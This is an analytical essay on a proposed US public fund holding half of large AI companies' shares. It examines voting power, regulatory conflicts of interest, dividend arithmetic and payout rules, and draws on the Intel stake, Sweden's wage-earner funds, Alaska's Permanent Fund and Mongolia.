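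With half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but it couldn't pass one alone. In practice, it would often have a majority of the votes cast, because some other shareholders wouldn't vote. If only 80% of the other shares voted at a meeting, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

The fund would also own a half stake in companies that compete with each other. The bill prohibits the commission from voting in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, because representatives at every company would pursue the same goals. For a similar reason, US competition law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors.

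The prohibition could also prevent the commission from slowing AI development, which is what Sanders most wants. In a press release from his Senate office, he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that their own engineers consider dangerous. If the fund votes to delay only one release, the other developer takes that company's customers, but if it votes to delay both, it has arguably coordinated competitors. A safety regulation that applied to both companies would avoid this problem.

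The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. It would also report once a year on what "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company had done. Another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so the drafters presumably meant the fund's representatives.

The bill also bars using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, so the commission could not spend one company's dividends on saving another. Congress could still use other federal money for a rescue, and the government would have an additional reason to do so if it owned half of the company.

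### Intel and the federal portfolio

In its largest existing deal, the government has agreed to a much more limited role as a shareholder. Its 9.9% stake in Intel, worth $8.9 billion at the time of the deal, comes with no board seat, and the government has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

Always voting with the board limits the government's power over Intel but strengthens the company's management. If the government votes its 9.9% this way, shareholders who want to replace a director need 50 of the remaining 90.1 percentage points, or 55.5% of the other votes. The government could avoid taking sides by splitting its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

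The government had gained about $35 billion on paper from the rise in Intel's share price by July 2026. It also decides which chips American companies may export, and CSIS notes that the government's financial interest in one company may conflict with its duty to regulate the whole industry.

The government has an even more direct conflict of interest with Nvidia and AMD, two other chip companies, although it owns no shares in either. It allows them to sell certain chips to China and receives part of the revenue. The export rules exist to protect national security, but the government now makes money from each sale it approves.

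The government's other deals extend beyond computer chips. With a 15% stake, the Defense Department is the largest shareholder of MP Materials, which operates the only rare earth mine in the United States. The government has also invested in the lithium developer Lithium Americas and the Canadian miner Trilogy Metals, according to CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026). Prospect also lists the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and quantum computing companies. To make these deals, officials used several laws, including the Defense Production Act, and converted government loans into shares (American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*).

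Officials chose these companies one at a time, without a qualifying test, so the risk that politicians will steer investments is greater than under a levy whose targets are named in law. CSIS warns of cronyism and of public distrust if companies seem to benefit from political connections. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public shareholding in principle but complain that the Intel deal was made with almost no public debate.

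Failed investments can also draw more political attention than successful ones. CSIS notes that Republicans attacked the Obama administration for years over Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt with a federal loan guarantee, while ignoring the success of Tesla, which the same program had supported. A fund's managers may therefore avoid risks that a private investor would take, or keep a weak company alive until after an election.

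### A regulator that owns shares

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's goals but think public shareholding would work against them. In their essay on Schneier on Security, they argue that a government that owned AI shares would have a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it does more harm than good. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too, so its managers would be as eager as any private investor for Nvidia to sell chips. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favorable policies than they lose by giving up shares. Axios noted the same incentive in President Trump's plan for voluntary stakes, and that incentive would fit his existing preference for light regulation of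 AI.

The effect on voters could be as important as the effect on officials. Sanders's fund would base its yearly payout on its market value. If a new safety law lowered AI share prices by 10%, the expected $1,000 per person would fall by about $100. Voters would notice that loss much more easily than the accidents the law prevented.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier use Norway as their historical example, arguing that the fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that dependence on oil companies has kept the government from acting on climate change. But Norway's dependence on its own oil industry comes from heavy taxes on oil profits and from shares that the state owns directly, including 67% of Equinor, the largest producer. It does not come from the fund, which cannot invest in Norwegian companies. Taxation, which they recommend as the better way to share AI profits,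 can therefore create a similar dependence.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* makes this reply in general terms, arguing that the economy already relies on AI companies doing well, so a fund would add little to the government's reluctance to restrain them. How much it adds depends on the size of the stake. Take again a company that pays $13 in tax on every $100 of profit and leaves $87 to its shareholders. The reply is persuasive for a 5% stake, which raises the public's share of that $100 from $13 to about $17. It is less so for a 50% stake, which raises the share to $56.50, more than four times what the public receives from tax alone.

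The same post suggests that a pause in AI development might not hurt the companies financially, because training ever larger models is what keeps them from making a profit. A pause could save them money in the short run, but it would delay the profits that investors expect, so the fund's value could fall even while the companies' accounts improved.

If a public fund owned 5% of every large company, it would gain little from a rule that protected one AI developer from a competitor, because it would own the same share of both. It would also own part of the banks and hospitals that want cheap AI. But it would still profit from rules that favored shareholders over workers or customers.

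The commission might offset the conflict of interest by using its votes to restrain a company instead of helping it grow. Senator Sanders gives this answer, and it fits the goals in his bill, which do not include maximizing returns. It works only as long as the commissioners care more about those goals than about the yearly payment. The president and Congress choose the commissioners, and both also have to face voters who receive that payment. The forum post puts more emphasis on the risk that the president gains too much influence over the fund, which would put power over AI in fewer hands. That risk is serious after the Supreme Court's ruling.

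Besides taxing AI companies, Nathan Sanders and Schneier want governments to run their own AI models, which would put pressure on private companies to behave better. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed training data. They concede that its performance doesn't seriously compete with that of the leading commercial models, so for now it would put little pressure on the companies behind them.

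### Voting, non-voting and veto shares

The rights attached to the shares affect each danger differently.

| Kind of share | Politicians steer investments | Government steers companies | State protects companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Possible | Likely if the stake is large | Likely, unless the fund uses its votes to restrain the company |
| Non-voting shares | Possible | Only by informal pressure or threats to sell | Likely |
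| A veto share with no claim on profits | Little to invest | Likely, but only on the decisions it covers | Unlikely, because the state earns nothing from it |

Many critics first object that the government could use its shares to choose a company's directors or block its products. Non-voting shares, which Dean Baker recommends, would prevent this. But the government would still profit when the company did, so it would have just as much reason to protect the company from strict regulation.

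The Trump administration received a veto share, often called a golden share, as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in 2025. It gives the president a say over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. The jobs there may have been worth saving, but this is also the kind of political influence on company decisions that critics warn about. A veto over an AI company could cover something narrower, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test.

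A government could have a fund collect the income through non-voting shares and give a separate safety agency a veto share that paid nothing. The agency would lose no money when it blocked a product. But the fund and the agency would still answer to the same president and Congress, and the agency could probably do the same work under an ordinary licensing law.

### When voters change their minds

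A fund also has to survive elections. In the mid-1970s, Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to union-controlled funds each year. If a company's yearly profit was 10% of its value, its number of shares would grow by 2% a year, and the funds would own half of the company after about 35 years.

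The law the Social Democrats passed in 1983 was much weaker. Companies paid a tax in cash, five regional funds used the money to buy shares, and no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. Tens of thousands of people still marched against the funds in Stockholm, many of them because they saw the law as a first step toward Meidner's plan. A center-right government abolished the funds after coming to power in 1991, and much of their money went to research foundations.

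The limits on voting did not save the funds, because opponents objected to who would control them in the long run. Ordinary Swedes also had little reason to defend the funds, since they held no shares of their own and received no yearly payment, unlike Alaskans, who are paid directly by their state's oil fund. One election was enough to end the Swedish funds, although supporters of public shareholding argue that ownership is harder to take away than a tax-funded benefit.

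The United States abandoned a public fund even sooner. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, payroll taxes were to build large reserves, and policymakers debated whether to invest them in private companies. According to the Hoover Institution, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, and many supporters of the New Deal worried that this would concentrate too much power in Washington. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up on building a reserve.

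A later Congress could end or change Sanders's fund by passing a new law. It could return the shares to the companies, sell them to cover a deficit, or keep them and change the commission's goals. An amendment rule like Canada's would make such changes harder, but in the United States a rule that binds later Congresses would probably have to be in the Constitution.

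## Turning shares into dividends

People who receive a yearly check from a public fund have a reason to defend it that Swedes never had. But to send checks, a fund that owns shares must collect dividends, sell shares or, if it can, borrow. Sanders's fund would need about ten times as much cash as AI companies are likely to pay in dividends.

### The promised $1,000

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

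"Dividend" here can mean either what a company pays its shareholders or what the fund would pay citizens. To pay out more than it receives, the fund would need another source of money. The table shows what it would receive at different dividend yields (yearly dividends as a percentage of the share price).

| Dividend yield | Cash for the fund | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
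| 1.04% | $73 billion | $214 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |

The average dividend yield for the S&P 500 is 1.04%, a record low according to *Dividenden-Gau* ("Dividend Disaster") (Fóri, 2026). AI companies mostly yield less. Nvidia earned $2.70 per share in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and its next quarterly dividend is $0.25. At that rate, it pays $1 a share per year, or roughly $24 billion in total, which is a yield of about 0.5% for a company worth $5 trillion.

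Nvidia's dividend is among the more generous from AI companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, expects to pay no cash dividends in the foreseeable future (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic has no plans to pay any soon either (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

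With half the votes, the fund could press directors to pay larger dividends. But every shareholder receives the same dividend per share, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. US shares cost roughly 25 to 30 times the past year's earnings per share. At 28 times, companies worth $14 trillion earn $500 billion a year. If they paid out all their profit, the fund's half would be $250 billion, or $735 per person. Nvidia's shares are cheaper relative to its profits, so it could pay a 5% dividend for a while, but only by paying out nearly all its profit.

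Many technology companies prefer to buy back their own shares. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, and dividends at the current rate account for about $6 billion of it. In a buyback, the cash goes to owners who sell. If a company with 100 shares buys two from private investors, a fund that keeps its 50 shares now owns about 51% of the company but has received no money.

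### Other sources of cash in the bill

Under the U.S. Senate bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. This would stop Congress from forcing a sale, but it does not clearly stop the commission that manages the fund from choosing to sell. The bill also gives the fund any "gain" from its shares, which an investor normally collects by selling. Axios therefore overstated the restriction when it reported that the fund could not sell its shares. It also reported that the bill did not explain how the fund would pay the 5%.

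Axios is right about the missing explanation. Apart from dividends and possible sales, the fund's only income would be interest on unspent cash. The bill gives the fund no power to borrow and no share of other tax revenue.

The 5% is also a limit on spending. The bill says the money is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for it every year. Congress could spend it on direct payments, health care, education or housing, so people might not receive $1,000 each even if the fund had plenty of cash.

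If the commission did sell shares, it would need to raise about $315 billion a year on top of the income from a 0.5% dividend yield, so it would have to sell 4.5% of its shares each year. After ten years, its stake in each company would have fallen from 50% to about 32%. If share prices rose by 8% a year, the fund would still grow, to about $9.5 trillion. Universities pay for part of their spending with similar sales from their endowments. But Sanders wants the votes as well as the money, and each sale would give up some votes.

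Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares. If Congress allowed this, it would preserve the votes. A fund that borrowed $315 billion a year at 4% interest would owe about $3.8 trillion after ten years. If share prices were then half their original level, the debt would exceed the value of the shares.

### Who bears the losses

The public would bear half of any fall in value, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses. If companies worth $14 trillion lost half their value, the public would lose $3.5 trillion.

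The government's budget could suffer too. If Congress had spent the fund's payments on child care and hospitals, a 50% fall would leave it $175 billion a year short, and it would have to raise that money elsewhere or cut spending. Revenue from taxes on investors' gains would fall at the same time.

Share prices can change a lot in a day. *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on one Friday in November 2026, at the end of its longest losing streak since February 2020. A $7 trillion fund would lose $259 billion in a fall of the same percentage, almost three quarters of its planned payout for the year.

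### How a payout rule handles a crash

The payout rule determines how much a fall in the fund's value cuts citizens' dividends, and how quickly. The simplest rule pays a fixed percentage of the fund's current value. Many funds instead use their average value over several years, so that one bad year reduces the payout less.

Suppose a fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and then loses half its value. In the fifth year, 5% of its current value is $175 billion, while 5% of its five-year average value of $6.3 trillion is $315 billion. The table continues the example, assuming that the remaining shares then return just over 5% a year, including dividends, and that the fund can sell shares when it needs cash.

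| Year | Payout at 5% of current value | Payout at 5% of five-year average | Fund's value under the average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $350 billion | $350 billion | $7.00 trillion |
| 5 | $175 billion | $315 billion | $3.50 trillion |
| 6 | $175 billion | $279 billion | $3.35 trillion |
| 7 | $175 billion | $241 billion | $3.24 trillion |
| 8 | $175 billion | $202 billion | $3.15 trillion |
| 9 | $175 billion | $163 billion | $3.11 trillion |

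Under the current-value rule, the payment halves at once, from $1,030 to $515, and the fund stays at $3.5 trillion. Under the average rule, people have several years to adjust and receive about $325 billion more in total from year 5 to year 9. But the fund pays out 9% of its value in year 5, when shares are cheap. By year 10 it is about 12% smaller than under the current-value rule, and later payments are smaller too.

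The average rule keeps more money invested in the fund during a boom. If the fund had doubled to $14 trillion in year 5, it would have paid out $420 billion instead of $700 billion.

If Congress guaranteed $350 billion a year whatever happened, the fund would, on the same assumptions, run out of money 13 years after the crash. A fund that paid out only the dividends it received would never have to sell shares, but each person would get about $100 a year.

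Sanders's bill averages month-end values within a single fiscal year, which smooths out a bad month but not a lasting crash. The average covers the year in which the money is to be spent, so nobody would know the exact amount until that year was over. For companies without a market price, the Treasury could use the most recent transaction, which may date from before the crash.

### Alaska's dividend

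Alaska has the longest record of paying residents from a public fund. In 1969, oil companies paid the state about $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent the money within a few years. In 1976, voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income would go into a Permanent Fund. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000, according to *Joseph Blasi*, an ImpactAlpha interview with a scholar of employee ownership. The state can invest the principal but not spend it, while legislators can spend the earnings by a simple majority vote.

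At first, the legislature planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers, and Alaska paid everyone $1,000 instead. After that, it used a formula that paid out roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years.

The formula's five-year average softened the financial crisis's effect on the dividend but also prolonged it. The dividend was $2,069 in 2008, before the fund's loss-making year, and did not reach its low of $878 until 2012. In 2014 it more than doubled, from $900 to $1,884, because the loss-making year had dropped out of the average.

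Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor in 2017 because the state constitution bars the legislature from committing most revenue in advance. The dividend therefore needs the legislature's approval each year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula. Sanders's bill would leave Americans' dividends open to the same kind of cuts.

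In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state could take from the fund each year, first to 5.25% and later to 5% of its average value over five years. The limit protected the fund but did not settle how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The old dividend formula remained in law, though the legislature stopped following it. In 2025 the formula would have produced about $3,800 per person, but the legislature approved $1,000.

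The division has been disputed every year since. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, residents received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. These changes are too large to come from a five-year average. In 2022, an election year, high oil prices gave legislators more to spend, and they added a one-time energy payment.

In 2026, Alaska's legislature passed a bill that set the dividend at $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, and nearly 600,000 residents qualified, according to the Office of the Alaska Governor's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that the state drew $4.0 billion from the Alaska Permanent Fund for its budget and the dividend. The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, or 15% of that. If the state had paid out the full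 amount, each recipient would have received more than $6,600.

Alaska has no income tax and has come to rely on the fund. The previous year's transfer of $3.8 billion made up about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend as they like, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). This reliance has hurt saving as well as the dividend. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, but for the second year in a row the state moved none of it into the protected principal to offset inflation (Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026)). The money is still invested, but a simple majority of legislators can vote to spend it.

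In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) argues that cutting dividends to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. Cutting each dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. Keithley adds that the richest fifth of American households average about $10,200 a year from property such as shares and rented homes, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth, so a dividend matters more to people with few investments. The argument is strong if the state could raise the money through an income tax instead, but weaker if the alternative is to close schools, which poorer families also need. Legislators faced a less stark choice in 2026 because a war had pushed up oil prices. Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*,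 describes how part of the windfall went to education.

### Effects on work and poverty

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend led people to work less, as critics of cash payments often predict. They found no detectable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began in 1982.

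Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects cancel out. Some people use the money to work fewer hours, but recipients also spend it at local shops and restaurants, which then hire more workers. The result is reassuring for payments of $1,000 or $2,000, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend lowered the state's poverty rate from 11.4% to 9.1% in 2011–2015, and the rate among rural Alaska Natives from about 28% to 22%. So even a modest payment can lift many people over the poverty line, though a $100 payment would do far less. This is particularly true of large families, because children receive the full amount.

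### Mongolia's election promises

Mongolian politicians promised citizens mining money before the mines had earned it. Before the 2008 parliamentary election, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugrik from mining, and the ruling party promised 1.5 million, then worth about $1,300. The two parties governed together after the election and created a Human Development Fund, which by 2011 was paying every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month, or about $17.

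Mining income did not cover these payments, so the government relied partly on money that mining companies paid in advance. It also gave citizens 1,072 shares each in the state coal company Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi. Shortly before the 2012 election, it offered to buy back some of those shares for cash. The monthly payments to all citizens ended that summer, after the vote. People who kept their shares waited most of a decade for the first dividend.

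An AI fund could go wrong in much the same way. Investors value AI companies for their expected future profits, and a party could promise voters a share of those profits now. Sanders's bill limits the damage by capping the payout at 5% and giving the fund no power to borrow, but a later Congress could change both rules. Alaska's rule has held since 2018, perhaps because the state depends on the fund too heavily to drain it.

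### Whom to pay

Norway moves money from its fund into the national budget, which pays for hospitals, schools and pensions, rather than sending checks to citizens. The guideline for these transfers is about 3% of the fund's value a year, the real return Norway expects the fund to earn over time. ImpactAlpha puts the transfers at about one fifth of the budget.

Norway can afford this because its fund is very large relative to its population. Prospect puts it at more than $390,000 per citizen, so 3% is about $11,700 each a year. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American. At 3%, it could spend about $620 per person a year.

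The table compares four uses of the money, first if the fund spends only a 0.5% dividend yield and then if it raises the full 5%. The number of displaced workers is an assumption.

| Use | Recipients | With $35 billion a year | With $350 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash payments | 340 million residents | $103 each | $1,029 each |
| Accounts for newborns | 3.6 million a year | $9,700 each | $97,000 each |
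| Public services | Whoever uses them | About 0.5% of federal spending | About 5% of federal spending |
| Aid to displaced workers | 5 million | $7,000 each | $70,000 each |

Equal payments are simple to run and hard to dispute. Officials need to know only who lives in the country, although even Alaska requires an application and a full calendar year of residence. But a payment to everyone is too small to replace the pay from a lost job. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If AI eliminated a tenth of that pay, workers would lose $1.2 trillion a year. Even if all the money went to the people affected, the full $350 billion would replace 29% of that loss, and $35 billion would replace 3%.

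Individual accounts give people shares instead of cash, which Vice President Vance calls "pre-distribution", according to Tom's Hardware. A later Congress would find it harder to take away an account than a yearly payment, because the shares belong to a named person. But accounts for newborns don't help a 45-year-old who loses a job this year. If owners can sell freely, those who need money will sell first, and ownership will become concentrated again.

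Public services can meet very different needs, which an equal payment cannot. New Mexico's state funds cover more than a quarter of the cost of its schools and more than three quarters of early childhood education, according to ImpactAlpha. But legislators can use the fund's money to replace taxes they would otherwise have raised. Schools then get no more than before, and the gain goes to taxpayers.

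Joseph Blasi, the scholar in the ImpactAlpha interview, would start by paying the people most affected by AI. Money would go first to retirees whose jobs it affected, then to workers close to retirement, and then to accounts for young children. Workers in the top 10% of incomes in their state would get nothing, and recipients would have to do some weekly work for nonprofits. More people would qualify over time.

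This puts the most money where the loss is greatest, but somebody has to decide who lost work because of AI. No New York employer named automation in its layoff notices, and a graduate who is never hired has no notice. Blasi would leave the definition to state legislatures and Congress. So even a fund that took shares without measuring automation would have to measure it before paying people. A government could instead support anyone who loses a job for any reason. Some of the money would go to people whom AI never affected, but nobody would have to prove why they lost their job.

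### When AI profits disappoint

A fund that owns only AI companies pays least when their profits disappoint. Whether this is a serious problem depends on why the profits disappoint.

If the technology falls short, few people lose their jobs and a small payment does little harm. Korinek and Lockwood have this case in mind when they describe public AI shares as insurance. But AI could also replace many workers while competition keeps its price low. A displaced bank clerk would then lose a salary, save a little on cheaper services, and receive almost nothing from a fund whose companies earn ordinary profits. Or a stock market crash could cause a recession, and people in construction and retail would lose their jobs just as the fund's payments fell by half.

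Alaska avoided a similar problem by investing its oil money in other assets. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, the fund still earned money from shares and property around the world, so the governor could turn to it. Sanders's fund would be more like an Alaskan fund that held only shares in oil companies. The commission could reduce the risk by selling some AI shares and buying a broad index, but the bill gives it no explicit power to buy shares in other companies.

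### People outside the country

A national fund also leaves out most of the people whose work AI may affect. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with software from an American developer, the call center's workers lose their jobs, but any dividend goes to US residents.

This gap is large for a claim based on lost work. It is at least as large for Sanders's own argument that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, because Americans are about 4% of humanity. $350 billion divided among everyone in the world would come to about $43 each.

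Other governments could buy AI shares on the market themselves, or tax the license fees that their companies pay to foreign developers and give the money to residents, as in Wossnig's simulation. Buying shares requires savings, which many countries with large call center industries lack. The tax raises money only where local companies buy the AI. In the example, the American bank buys the software at home, so the Philippines would have no license fee to tax.
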